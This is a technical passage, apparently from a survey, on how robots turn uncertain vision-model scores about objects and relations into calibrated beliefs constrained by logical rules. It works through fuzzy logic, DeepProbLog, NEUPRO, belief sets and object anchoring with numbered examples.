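Two of the models found every object in the kitchen but still made mistakes about the relations between those objects. The third also missed or misnamed some objects. These errors affect the atoms too, because an object missing from the list can't appear in any of them.

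Azirar and colleagues define a belief with a probability for each atom, but in their experiments every atom is either true or false, so a rule check has no weak scores to use. An atom that the VLM leaves out counts as false, whether the VLM classified it as false or failed to detect it.

### Models that write the knowledge graph

A multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images, can write entries for the knowledge base directly. *Bridging Bots* (Martorana, Urgese and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models or combinations of models. Each received pictures of a simulated kitchen, an instruction to tidy it, and an ontology, and had to produce two *knowledge graphs*, one describing the kitchen and the other listing the robot's actions. A knowledge graph is a set of three-part statements such as "jar-1, has location, countertop-1".

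The main measure was compliance, the share of a graph's classes and properties that the ontology defines. Each setup ran ten times. Median compliance was 0.90 for GPT-o1, 0.86 for LLaMA 4 Maverick and 0.51 for LLaMA 4 Scout. It was zero for GPT-4.1-nano and for an older pairing of LLaVA with LLaMA 3.

Some failures came more from the setup than from the model. When the software retrieved the ontology from a database instead of putting all of it in the prompt, neither GPT model produced a valid graph, although the other models did reasonably well. Newer models would probably make fewer errors of form.

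Compliance doesn't measure truth, so a graph that puts the jar in the wrong cupboard can score 1.0. The SHACL checks in the same study also test only structure. In one of the published action graphs, by GPT-o1, the robot picks up the jam, opens the fridge and puts the jam down, but the graph doesn't specify where. A robot with one gripper would also have to open the fridge while holding the jam. The graphs contain no probabilities.

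### Soft truth values

Labeling every atom in a photograph is slow, but people can often judge the conclusion at a glance. For example, a person can label a photograph "unsafe" if it shows a robot holding scissors next to someone. If a rule derives "unsafe" from the atoms, a network can learn to score the atoms from those labels alone.

For this to work, the rule has to accept scores and return a score, called a *soft truth value*, between 0 for false and 1 for true. The usual definition of "not a" is 1 − a. For "a and b", designers can choose among the three fuzzy-logic formulas from the ROAD-R experiments. Subtracting the result from 1 gives "not both". The table shows the results for holding(cup) at 0.6 and on(cup, table) at 0.7.

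| Formula for "and" | Truth of "not both" | Gradient for holding(cup) | Gradient for on(cup, table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | −1 | −1 |
| Gödel | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | −1 | 0 |

A *gradient* measures how much the result changes when one score changes slightly. A gradient of −0.7 means that raising holding(cup) by 0.01 makes the rule about 0.007 less true. Gradients determine which scores training moves and how far.

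The choice of formula therefore affects what the network learns. Training with the product lowers both scores, while training with Gödel lowers only holding(cup), the smaller of the two, even if on(cup, table) is the wrong one. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) calls this "single-passing". An advantage of Gödel, according to *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), is that the gradient is nearly always 1 for one of the inputs, so it neither fades nor explodes as it passes through many rules.

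Łukasiewicz moves both scores equally, only while they add up to more than 1. Otherwise the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from that example. According to *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), this can affect as much as half of all possible inputs. This does no harm for the exclusion rule.

A zero gradient is a serious problem for a rule that needs many conditions at once. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) states that with n inputs, the Łukasiewicz gradient is nonzero only if the scores add up to more than n − 1. Suppose a rule has five conditions, each with a score of 0.75. Their sum, 3.75, is less than 4, so Łukasiewicz gives the rule a truth of 0 and no gradient. The product gives 0.24 and a usable gradient, although that gradient also fades if some scores are close to 0.

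*logLTN* (2023) cites a comparison of fuzzy operators that found the product most suitable for training when computed with logarithms, which avoid multiplying many small numbers. But a formula that trains well doesn't necessarily produce a calibrated probability. The product is the true probability of "a and b" only if the two atoms are independent, and mutually exclusive atoms are not independent.

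### How a label reaches the image model

Suppose a safety rule classifies a scene as unsafe if the robot is holding an object, the object is sharp, and the object is close to a person. In one photograph, the network gives holding(scissors) a score of 0.9 and close(scissors, person) a score of 0.4. The ontology gives sharp(scissors) a score of 1. Under the product formula, "unsafe" gets a score of 0.9 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.36.

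A person has marked the photograph "unsafe", so the score should have been near 1. *Cross-entropy*, a common measure of the error, is −ln(0.36) here, or about 1.02. Its gradient is about −1.1 for holding(scissors) and −2.5 for close(scissors, person). Training reduces the error by raising both scores, but it has a stronger effect on the closeness score, which was the main reason the rule's result was low. The gradient then passes back to the network's weights, as it would if someone had labelled the closeness atom directly.

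If the person had marked the photograph "safe", the signal would be less informative. The gradients would be about 0.6 and 1.4, so training would lower both scores, even though only one atom needs to be false for the scene to be safe. If the robot really was holding the scissors, but at a safe distance, lowering the score for holding(scissors) would be a mistake that training on other photographs has to correct. If the photographs are too similar to correct it, the network can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it reaches correct conclusions from atoms whose learned meanings don't match their names.

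### Logic Tensor Networks and DeepProbLog

Logic Tensor Networks is one of two early systems that established the main ways of training networks through logic. Donadello and colleagues applied it to photographs, describing each bounding box by the detector's score for every class and the coordinates of two corners. Each predicate is a small network that takes these numbers for one or two boxes and returns a soft truth value.

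Training adjusts the network weights to make the whole knowledge base as true as possible. The knowledge base holds labelled facts, such as "box 1 contains a cat", and general rules, such as "if x is part of y, then y is not part of x". People still label the facts, and the rules add information that the labels lack.

General rules such as "every cat has a tail" have exceptions, and the system's scoring should allow for them. Suppose the rule has a truth value of 1 for nine cats and 0.1 for a tenth, whose tail is out of view. Taking the minimum would give the whole rule a score of 0.1. Donadello and colleagues instead used the harmonic mean, which gives 0.53 here, so a single exception lowers the score less.

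The test used about 10,000 photographs with 20 kinds of object and 39 kinds of part. The system scored 0.800 at classifying indoor objects, against 0.756 for the detector it was built on. The original detector scored higher on animals, by 0.05, and on vehicles, by 0.037. The score for part-of relations among indoor objects was 0.623 with half of the training data removed, slightly better than the 0.598 with all the data. More data should not make the result worse, so differences of this size, including the gain on indoor objects, may be mostly chance.

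The evidence on bad labels is more useful for a robotics team. The researchers deliberately corrupted between 10% and 40% of the training labels. Accuracy fell less with the rules than without them, and the gap grew as more labels were corrupted.

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) removed the labels on atoms altogether. It extends the ProbLog language with *neural predicates*, whose probabilities come from a network. In the best-known test, the system received pairs of images of handwritten digits, labelled only with their sum, such as 8 for a 3 and a 5. The program contained the rule for addition, and the network had to learn to recognise each digit.

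A sum of 8 has nine possible explanations, from 0 + 8 to 8 + 0. The program multiplies the probabilities of the two digits in each explanation and adds the nine products. If the total is too low, training raises the probabilities of the digits in those explanations, especially when the other digit in the pair is already likely. Thousands of image pairs with different sums provide enough information to identify the right explanations, though a single pair does not. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate than an ordinary network trained to predict the sum directly. Unlike the ordinary network, it could also add longer numbers without further training.

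A smaller example from the same work shows how the logic distributes the training signal. A player flips two coins and draws a red or blue ball, and wins if either coin shows heads or the ball is red. The network assigns heads a probability of 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and a red ball has probability 0.5. The probability of losing is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.04, so the probability of winning is 0.96. The gradient of the winning probability is 0.4 for the first coin and 0.05 for the second. The second coin matters only if the first shows tails and the ball is blue, which has a probability of 0.05.

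Manhaeve and colleagues also trained networks on a related game with one coin and two urns. After training on 256 games, the system predicted the outcomes of all 64 test games. The researchers also checked the two networks and found that they classified the coins and colours correctly. This check matters because correct outcomes alone don't prove that the networks learned the intended concepts.

### NEUPRO: learning safety predicates on a real robot

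Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, apply the idea to robot safety with a system called NEUPRO. People write the safety rules in advance, and the system learns only the groundings of their predicates. It processes a photograph in four steps:

1. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from their names, locates the objects that the rules mention and produces a numerical description of each.
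2. A small network turns these descriptions into a soft truth value for each atom, such as 0.81 for holding(robot, scissors).
3. For each set of objects that a rule could apply to, the system multiplies the scores of the rule's conditions. If a condition contains "not", it uses 1 minus the score.
4. If a rule could apply to several sets of objects, a soft "or" combines the results. It is a smooth version of taking the highest score, which lets every candidate receive some of the training signal.

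The training labels record whether a photograph satisfies each rule. The error is the cross-entropy between those labels and the system's results, summed over the rules relevant to the photograph. A mask excludes the other rules, so a photograph of a cupboard doesn't need a label for a rule about knives.

The researchers also collected REASON, a dataset of photographs of a real robot, safety rules and labels, covering seven tasks. In "Above", for example, holding a cup above a laptop is unsafe but holding a towel there is safe. In "Close", the danger is a sharp object near a person. The table gives the share of test scenes that each method classified correctly. The black-box classifiers are networks trained separately for each task to classify images directly as "safe" or "unsafe". Qwen3.5 is a VLM with 9 billion parameters.

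| Task | Black-box classifier | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 with the rules in its prompt | NEUPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Cabinet | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Near | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Above | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Collision | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Close | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Pointing | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| All tasks jointly | Not applicable | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

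The joint result, 0.92 against 0.55, is the most striking, but the comparison favors NEUPRO, which trained on photographs from these tasks while Qwen3.5 did not. Qwen3.5 is also a small model, as is the other VLM in the study, DeepSeek-VL2, which has only 4 billion parameters. A much larger VLM might close a good part of the gap. Yang and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters was about as good as GPT-5 at judging predicates.

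Comparing NEUPRO with the black-box classifiers is a better test of what the rules add, since the classifiers trained on the same tasks. They averaged about 0.91 over the seven tasks, compared with 0.98 for NEUPRO. The two methods tied on "Cabinet", and most of NEUPRO's advantage came from "Near" and "Occlusion". NEUPRO's joint score is lower than its average on separate tasks, so learning all the tasks together probably reduces accuracy somewhat. But one system then covers every task, and its output includes the atoms behind each warning, for example that the gripper is holding scissors and that the scissors are close to a person.

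Putting the rules in Qwen3.5's prompt did not improve its results overall, and made them considerably worse on "Collision" and "Pointing". Another test, run without the rules, may explain part of the difficulty. Qwen3.5 misjudged every scene in which the robot held a hard object above a laptop but got 96% of those with a soft object right, apparently because it answered "safe" almost every time. NEUPRO got all of both kinds right. Its network only has to judge whether the object is above the laptop, because the knowledge base supplies the fact that cups are hard and towels are soft.

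This division of work also makes the predicates reusable. Ye and colleagues applied learned predicates to objects that were not in the training set and to tasks other than the one they were learned for, and accuracy stayed high in both cases. A black-box classifier has no separate "close" predicate to reuse, so a new task requires training a new classifier.

There is little evidence on how accurate the individual predicates are. The researchers tested eight of them on five images each, and NEUPRO did better than both VLMs. But a predicate that is right on all five images could still have a true error rate as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. There is more evidence for the accuracy on whole tasks, but it can't replace a test of the predicates, since a system can reach the right verdict even when it judges some predicates incorrectly.

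NEUPRO also works from one still image at a time, so it can't distinguish a glass sliding towards the edge of a table from one standing still near it. REASON includes photographs from several viewpoints, but NEUPRO uses only one for each decision, so an object can hide a hazard that is visible in another photograph.

The most dangerous failure is probably an object that Grounding DINO misses. If the detector overlooks a knife, the system creates no atoms for it, so the rule about sharp objects has nothing to apply to and no warning follows. A missing fact in the knowledge base has a similar effect. If nobody has recorded that a box cutter is sharp, the system can locate it perfectly and still treat it as harmless. In both cases, the scene would look safe to someone reading the log, which would contain no weak or conflicting scores.

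## Combining uncertain scores with the rules

A geometric formula, a trained classifier and a VLM can all return 0.7 for on(cup, table), but the number may not mean the same thing in each case. A program has to convert these scores into probabilities before combining them with rules. It can then compute a probability distribution over complete states of the scene.

### Calibration

To check calibration, a team collects scored atoms that people have labeled true or false, groups them by score, and compares each group's average score with the share of its atoms that are true. If 200 atoms have scores close to 0.9 but only 150 of them (75%) are true, the model is overconfident by about 0.15 in that group. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*.

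A well-calibrated model can still be useless. When each of twenty objects rests on one other, about 5.3% of the on(x, y) atoms are true. A model that gave every atom a score of 0.053 would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the robot couldn't use its scores to distinguish true atoms from false ones.

*Platt scaling* is a common way to correct scores after training. It first converts a score p to its log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and then computes

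calibrated score = 1/(1 + e^−(az + b)).

The numbers a and b come from fitting the formula to labelled examples. If a is less than 1, scores move towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. The number b shifts all the scores up or down, which corrects a tendency to predict "true" or "false" too often. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1), which is the right correction for the 200 atoms above.

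*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) contrasts this method with *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's outputs by one fitted number and suits choices among many classes. It has no equivalent of b. Neither method helps if a model gives false atoms higher scores than true ones, because both preserve the order of the scores.

A single correction may not suit every scene. *Calibrated Probabilistic Obstruction Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Grasping in Clutter* (Tran, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that takes objects out of piles. A VLM scores whether one object blocks another, and the system adjusts a and b according to how many pairs the VLM scored in that scene. It then combines the result with evidence from depth and the estimated outlines of partly hidden objects. With Gemini Robotics as the VLM, the calibration error fell from 0.1416 to 0.0185.

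Uncalibrated scores can be worse than no scores. *Language as a Sensor* (2026) describes a robot that combines camera images with spoken or written hints about where an object is. On a measure where higher is better, the robot's belief scored −0.60 with vision alone. Adding hints interpreted by three systems built on general-purpose models lowered the score to between −1.85 and −6.22, because those systems were too confident about the wrong places. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, Wu and Yu (2025) prove that a planner will settle on a plan, but the guarantee fails if the calibration error is too large.

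### The belief formula

Suppose a program has a calibrated score p for each atom. It calculates the belief in three steps:

1. For each state, multiply p for every atom that is true in the state by 1 − p for every atom that is false.
2. Set the result to zero for every state that the factual rules forbid.
3. Divide the remaining results by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1.

Azran and colleagues use this formula in their household planner, and Tran and colleagues use it on a real robot. The first step treats the atoms as independent, as if learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the others.

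For the cup, with scores of 0.6 for holding(cup) and 0.7 for on(cup, table), the calculation is:

| State | Product of the scores | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the gripper | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Only on the table | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0 (forbidden) |

Z, the total for the three allowed states, is 0.58. The *conflict mass*, which Tran and colleagues call the "rejected mass", is 1 − Z = 0.42.

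Both raw scores were above 0.5, but neither atom's probability reaches 0.5 once the rule is applied. The cup is still more likely to be on the table than in the gripper, because removing a state and rescaling doesn't change the ratios between the remaining states.

### What dividing by Z hides

The same calculation for three pairs of scores shows why the belief alone isn't enough:

| Scores | Conflict mass | Gripper | Table | Neither |
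|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the image model gave near-certain scores to two claims that can't both be true. Something is badly wrong, perhaps two cups sharing one name. But the belief is split about evenly between the gripper and the table, so a planner that received only the belief would treat this as ordinary uncertainty. The log therefore has to include Z as well as the belief.

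The last row shows the opposite problem. The image model gave both atoms a score of 0.5, which means complete uncertainty, yet the conflict mass is 0.25. These scores don't contradict each other, since the cup could be in the gripper with probability 0.5 and on the table otherwise. The 0.25 arises only because the formula treats the atoms as independent.

The two causes are easy to separate for a single pair. If the scores add up to more than 1, the excess is the lowest probability that "both" could have, however the atoms are related. This excess is 0.90 in the first row, 0.30 in the second and zero in the third. Real contradiction therefore accounts for nearly all of the conflict mass in the first row and none of it in the third.

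Small amounts of conflict also add up. If a scene has 20 separate pairs of exclusive atoms, each with a conflict mass of 0.05, Z for the whole scene is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The total conflict mass is then about 0.64, although no single pair has much conflict. An alarm based on the total would go off mainly in crowded scenes, so it is better to record the conflict for each rule or group of rules.

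Calibration also changes the conflict mass. Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = 0 lowers two scores of 0.95 to 0.81 each, and the conflict mass from 0.90 to 0.66. An engineer comparing conflict mass across robots would need to know whether each robot computed it before or after calibration.

Another option is weighted rules, which make forbidden states unlikely instead of impossible. *Learning to Reason about Contextual Knowledge for Planning under Uncertainty* (Cui, Amiri and colleagues) applies one such method, *Markov logic*, to simulated driving. In Markov logic, a state that breaks a rule loses probability according to the rule's weight. Suppose breaking the cup rule divides a state's product by 10. With scores of 0.6 and 0.7, "both" gets a belief of 0.07. With two scores of 0.95 it gets 0.48, so the belief still shows the contradiction. Weighted rules would also allow for the moment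 when the gripper has closed on the cup but not yet lifted it. The drawback is that a planner may have to prepare for states that really are impossible.

### Why Z can be hard to compute

Z, the sum of the products for all the states that obey the rules, is called a *weighted model count*. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, note that many systems also use −log Z as the error when training their networks. Two atoms have four states, but the 380 on(x, y) atoms for twenty objects have 2^380, a 115-digit number of states that no computer can list in full.

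There is a shortcut for rules that allow at most one atom in a group to be true. The program goes through the atoms one at a time, updating the probability that none so far is true and the probability that exactly one is. For the cup, these are 0.4 and 0.6 after the first atom, and 0.12 and 0.46 after the second. The final two add up to 0.58, which is Z. If no atom belongs to more than one group, the program multiplies the groups' values of Z together, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

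Multiplying the groups' values fails when groups overlap. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) gives an example with three atoms, x, y and z, each with a probability of 0.5. At most one of x and y can be true, and at most one of y and z. Five of the eight equally likely states obey both rules, so Z, the total probability of the allowed states, is 5/8. Multiplying the two groups' values gives 3/4 × 3/4, or 9/16, which is too low because it ignores that both rules depend on y.

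In kitchens, these groups often overlap. Each cup can stand on at most one saucer, and each saucer can hold at most one cup, so the atom on(cup-1, saucer-1) belongs to two groups. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) shows that for pairing rules like these, a program can find the most likely state quickly, but computing Z is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. With arbitrary exclusions between atoms, even finding the most likely state is hard in general.

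These results describe the worst case. *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* (2024) points out that exact calculation takes time proportional to the number of atoms if the rules have a low *treewidth*, which roughly means that they don't tie many atoms together in loops. Marra, Genevès and colleagues describe two other remedies in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026). A program can compile the rules into a circuit once and reuse it for every frame, though the circuit may be enormous. Or it can compute upper and lower limits on Z that get closer together the longer it runs, and stop when time is up.

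A limit on Z is often enough. In the system of Tran and colleagues, the rules forbid loops, such as the mug blocking the bowl while the bowl blocks the mug, because the robot could then remove neither object first. Counting all possible loops is hard, so the system uses only loops of two objects to limit Z. The probability of avoiding one such loop is 1 minus the product of its two scores, and multiplying these probabilities over all pairs gives an upper limit on Z. The system considers only the most probable loop-free arrangements and uses the limit to calculate how much probability it could have missed. It made the same decision as the exact calculation 99.74% of the time while considering 56 times fewer arrangements. In real-world tests, the robot succeeded in 77.8% of trials on average.

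### Minimal belief sets

A robot doesn't need the probability of every state to make a plan. Azran and Keren keep a *minimal belief set*, the smallest set of allowed states whose combined belief reaches a chosen threshold. They find it with an algorithm called PRaVaSS (Probability-Ranked Valid State Search), which works as follows:

1. Start a queue with the state in which every atom has its more likely value.
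2. Take the state with the largest product of scores from the queue.
3. If it obeys the rules, add it to the set and its belief to a running total.
4. Whether or not it obeys the rules, add to the queue every new state that differs from it in one atom.
5. Stop when the total reaches the threshold. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The paper's worked example has three atoms, with scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. We can call them holding(cup), on(cup, table) and open(cupboard), and suppose the cup must be either in the gripper or on the table, but not both. Z, the total probability of the states that satisfy this rule, is 0.54. With a threshold of 0.8, the search takes four states from the queue, and the cupboard is open in all of them.

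| Order | Where the cup is | Product of the scores | Belief | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Table | 0.378 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Both | 0.252 | Forbidden | 0.70 |
| 3 | Neither | 0.162 | Forbidden | 0.70 |
| 4 | Gripper | 0.108 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The result is a set of two states. The forbidden states matter to the search because moving the cup from the table to the gripper changes two atoms, and the state in between breaks the rule. If the search ignored forbidden states until the end, it would next add the state with the cup on the table and the cupboard closed. That would bring the total to 0.778, just short of the threshold, and the set would end with three states instead of two.

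Azran and Keren prove that PRaVaSS always finds the smallest set for a given belief. The proof doesn't require an exact Z. If the program divides by a number that is too large, such as the Z of a few non-overlapping groups, it underestimates every state's belief but keeps the states in the same order. The set may then be larger than necessary, but its true total belief still reaches the threshold. If the underestimated beliefs add up to less than the threshold, the search runs out of states and can report the failure.

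With many rules, the search can still take exponentially long in the worst case. In the tests, it finished within 10 seconds on 97% of cases at a threshold of 0.99, compared with 76% for listing every state. Listing never succeeded with more than 24 atoms. PRaVaSS handled up to 34 atoms at the 0.99 threshold and up to 61, which is still a small scene, at 0.5.

### Three test domains

The main experiments used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that is now well behind the best. Platt scaling calibrated its scores on separate images. There were three domains:

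- Photorealistic Blocksworld has rendered images of three to eight blocks and spheres, which the robot has to restack. The test set has 1,200 images, and shadows and hidden edges make the atoms hard to judge.
- Groceries World has 600 test images of a robot with one gripper sorting groceries between tables.
- ALFWorld has 2,000 test images of household tasks, in which some objects are inside closed containers and no image model could see them.

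The Fast Downward planner derived the rules for the first two domains from their action definitions. It found no useful rules for ALFWorld, so the researchers wrote a few by hand, for example that the robot can hold only one object.

The next table compares the single best guess with a minimal belief set at a threshold of 0.9.

| Domain | Best guess is the true state | Set contains the true state | Average number of states in the set |
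|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic Blocksworld | 79% | 93% | 4.4 |
| Groceries World | 28% | 78% | 27 |
| ALFWorld | 52% | 86% | 1,039 |

In Groceries World, sets that should have contained the true state at least 90% of the time did so only 78% of the time. So calibrating each atom's score didn't fully calibrate the belief about whole states. An ALFWorld set of a thousand states is too large for a person to read, but they could still read which atoms differ between the states.

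### Planning success

For the planning test, Azran and Keren ranked the states with PRaVaSS, then searched for the largest group of top-ranked states that one plan could handle. They left out ALFWorld, where the robot would first have to look for hidden objects. A plan counted as a success if it reached the goal from the true state.

| Method | Photorealistic Blocksworld | Groceries World |
|---|---|---|
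| Single best guess | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Treating low-confidence atoms as unknown | 16.8% | 73.3% |
| Belief set with only non-overlapping rules | 16.2% | 73.2% |
| Belief set with all the rules | 32.6% | 80.0% |

The third row shows that in Blocksworld, belief sets that used only some of the rules did no better than the best guess. Those rules probably left many impossible states near the top of the ranking, and a planner that has to prepare for impossible states can prepare for fewer possible ones.

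The rules don't explain the whole gain, though. In a repeat of the experiment, the best-guess method and the method that treats low-confidence atoms as unknown also received all the rules. Belief sets still beat the second method by 15.7 percentage points in Blocksworld and 5.2 in Groceries World. Computing Z exactly changed the success rate by at most 0.7 points, as one would expect if only the order of the states matters.

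Two thirds of the Blocksworld plans still failed. A planner given the true state succeeded every time, so the failures came from perception and from the choice of states to plan for. The best guess was the true state in 79% of Blocksworld images in the first experiment, but in only about 17% of cases (200 of 1,200) in the planning experiment. The two experiments must have differed in some way, so it is safer to compare methods within each experiment than across them.

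A low total belief in the chosen states could also be a warning that the plan may fail. Across groups of Blocksworld tasks, the average total had a correlation of 0.866 with the success rate. This is encouraging, but the groups differed in number of objects and plan length. Larger scenes probably lower both the total and the success rate, which would produce a strong correlation even if the total were no use for distinguishing good plans from bad ones in scenes of the same size.

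Azran and Keren repeated the planning test with five models whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | Blocksworld, best guess | Blocksworld, belief set | Groceries, best guess | Groceries, belief set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (repeat) | 16.7% | 32.4% | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 18.3% | 37.8% | 31.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.3% | 55.4% | 33.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35.0% | 84.1% | 66.2% | 80.5% |
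| Gemma 4 E4B | 17.6% | 32.2% | 11.5% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.8% | 42.8% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

Belief sets helped every model in Blocksworld and four of the six in Groceries World. The largest gains came from models whose best guess was often wrong but whose scores still carried information. For the two smallest Gemma models in Groceries World, the scores were too vague for any method to use. A current frontier model would presumably make better first guesses, so belief sets would help it less.

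A smaller test on 115 ALFWorld tasks looked at hidden objects. The researchers gave the system the correct rules and set the probability of every hidden atom to 0.5. The best guess succeeded in 72.2% of tasks and the belief set in 93.0%. After the system revealed one hidden fact, these rates rose to 80.0% and 96.5%. Treating uncertain atoms as unknown succeeded almost as often as the belief set (90.4% before the fact was revealed and 93.0% after) and took less than half the planning time. The belief-set method took about two and a half minutes to plan each task, which is too slow for a robot in a kitchen.

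### When errors occur together

The belief formula assumes that errors on different atoms are independent, but one shadow can cause errors on several atoms at once. In the Franka experiment by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 got both "holding" and "gripper empty" wrong on nearly 40% of images. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 16%.

Rules can miss such errors and can also strengthen the mistaken belief. Suppose the model overlooks the sponge in the gripper and gives holding(sponge) a score of 0.1 and "gripper empty" a score of 0.9. If the rule is that exactly one of the two is true, Z is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The belief that the gripper is empty rises from 0.9 to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, because the formula multiplies the two scores as if they were independent evidence, although both come from the same mistake. The conflict mass is only 0.18, compared with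 0.5 for two scores of 0.5.

Azran and Keren measured the effect of the independence assumption in a simulation. They took real GPT-4.1 scores and simulated a disturbance, such as bad lighting, that would reverse a whole block of scores together with a fixed probability. The program received scores that correctly allowed for the disturbance, but it was not told that the atoms would change together. At a threshold of 0.9, the average gap between a set's belief total and its true probability never exceeded 4.4 percentage points. The sets grew to up to 4.6 times the necessary size and contained the true state in 84% to 98% of cases.

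Some results were much weaker than the averages suggest. In one ALFWorld setting, only 27% of the sets actually reached the threshold of 0.9. The best guess did far worse, falling to 3.8% in Groceries World, but only when the disturbance had a 50% chance of occurring. The affected scores were then all 0.5, so any guess was arbitrary. With rarer disturbances, the best guess did as well as it had without any. The simulation also assumed well-calibrated scores. Results could be worse with a real shadow that made the model confidently wrong, as with the sponge.

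Assuming that scores are independent can distort a belief even when every score is right. Suppose a cup is in the gripper 30% of the time, on the table 35% of the time and elsewhere 35% of the time, and the image model gives exactly 0.30 for the gripper and 0.35 for the table. These scores are already consistent with the rule that the cup can't be in both places. But the formula multiplies them as if they were independent, which gives "both" some probability. It then removes that state and rescales the rest, which gives 0.22 for the gripper, 0.27 for the table and 0.51 for elsewhere. This in effect applies the rule twice, so the robot underestimates the chance that the cup is on the table. In a setting where the designer knows that the cup can't be elsewhere, adding that as a rule reduces the problem.

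Researchers disagree about how much the independence assumption matters in training. Van Krieken and colleagues use the example of a traffic light that can't be red and green at once, which follows the same logic as the cup. If a network scores the two colours independently, the probability of "both" is zero only if one of the scores is zero. Training that minimises −log Z therefore pushes the network to rule out one colour, even with no evidence about which. The group's follow-up, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), proves that such a network can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts, so it can't detect that it has learned a reasoning shortcut.

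Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) reply in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that the bias towards one arbitrary answer comes from applying the methods improperly. The belief formula avoids the strict form of the problem, because dividing by Z can produce a belief split almost evenly between the gripper and the table. But it produces that split from two scores of 0.95, which can't both be calibrated.

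Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice. A system can instead represent the links between atoms directly. Wu and Yu use a *Markov random field*, a network of atoms in which each link records how two atoms tend to vary together. Their planner succeeded in about 91% of simulated stacking tasks, but it could also look again when unsure, so the result doesn't show how much modelling the links helped. Someone also has to learn or specify the links, and which ones matter most may depend on the lighting and camera position in a particular kitchen.

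## Following the same object over time

Scores from several frames are useful only if the software matches each one to the right object. Suppose the software names the only cup in view cup-1 in one frame and cup-2 in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. It gives holding(cup-1) a score of 0.95 in the first frame and on(cup-2, table) the same score in the second. At least one score is almost certainly wrong, but the pair breaks no rule, since one cup can be in the gripper while another is on the table. The opposite mistake, giving two cups the same name, makes the check report conflicts that don't exist, and better rules would not fix either mistake.

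Detectors can easily mistake one object for another. *Maintaining a Reliable World Model using Action-aware Perceptual Anchoring* (Liang, Choi and Kwok, 2021) describes a detector that numbered objects of each type in order of appearance. When an object left the view or the order changed, the detector could give its number to a different object. Anchors are meant to prevent this.

### What an anchor contains

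Zuidberg Dos Martires, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Learning and Reasoning With Noisy Data for Probabilistic Anchoring*, define an anchor using these parts:

- a set X of symbols for individual objects, such as cup-1
- a set P of predicates, such as red
- a set Π of *percepts*, pieces of sensor data that each come from one object, such as a patch of the image
- a set Φ of measurable attributes, such as colour and position, with possible values D(Φ)
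- a *predicate grounding relation* g ⊆ P × Φ × D(Φ), which lists the attribute values that fit each predicate, for example that a colour histogram with its peak in a certain range fits "red"

The anchor for object x at time t is a record that holds the symbol x, its percepts, the measured attributes and the predicates that fit them. The relation g covers only properties of single objects, so a system has to compare the positions stored in two anchors to ground on(cup-1, table-1).

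Three operations maintain the anchors. *Acquire* creates an anchor when a detected object matches no existing anchor. *Re-acquire* updates an existing anchor when a detected object matches it, even after a long absence. *Track* uses an inferred position to update the anchor of an object the camera can't currently see.

### Matching detections to anchors

Deciding which detection belongs to which anchor is called *data association*. *Semantic Relational Object Tracking* (Persson, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues, 2019) compares each detection with each anchor on class, colour, position, size and the time since the last sighting. Each comparison gives a similarity between 0 and 1. For position, it is e^−d, where d is the distance between the old and new positions. For size, it is the sum of the smaller values in each dimension divided by the sum of the larger values, so boxes of 8 × 8 ×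 10 cm and 8 × 8 × 9 cm have a similarity of 25/26, or about 0.96.

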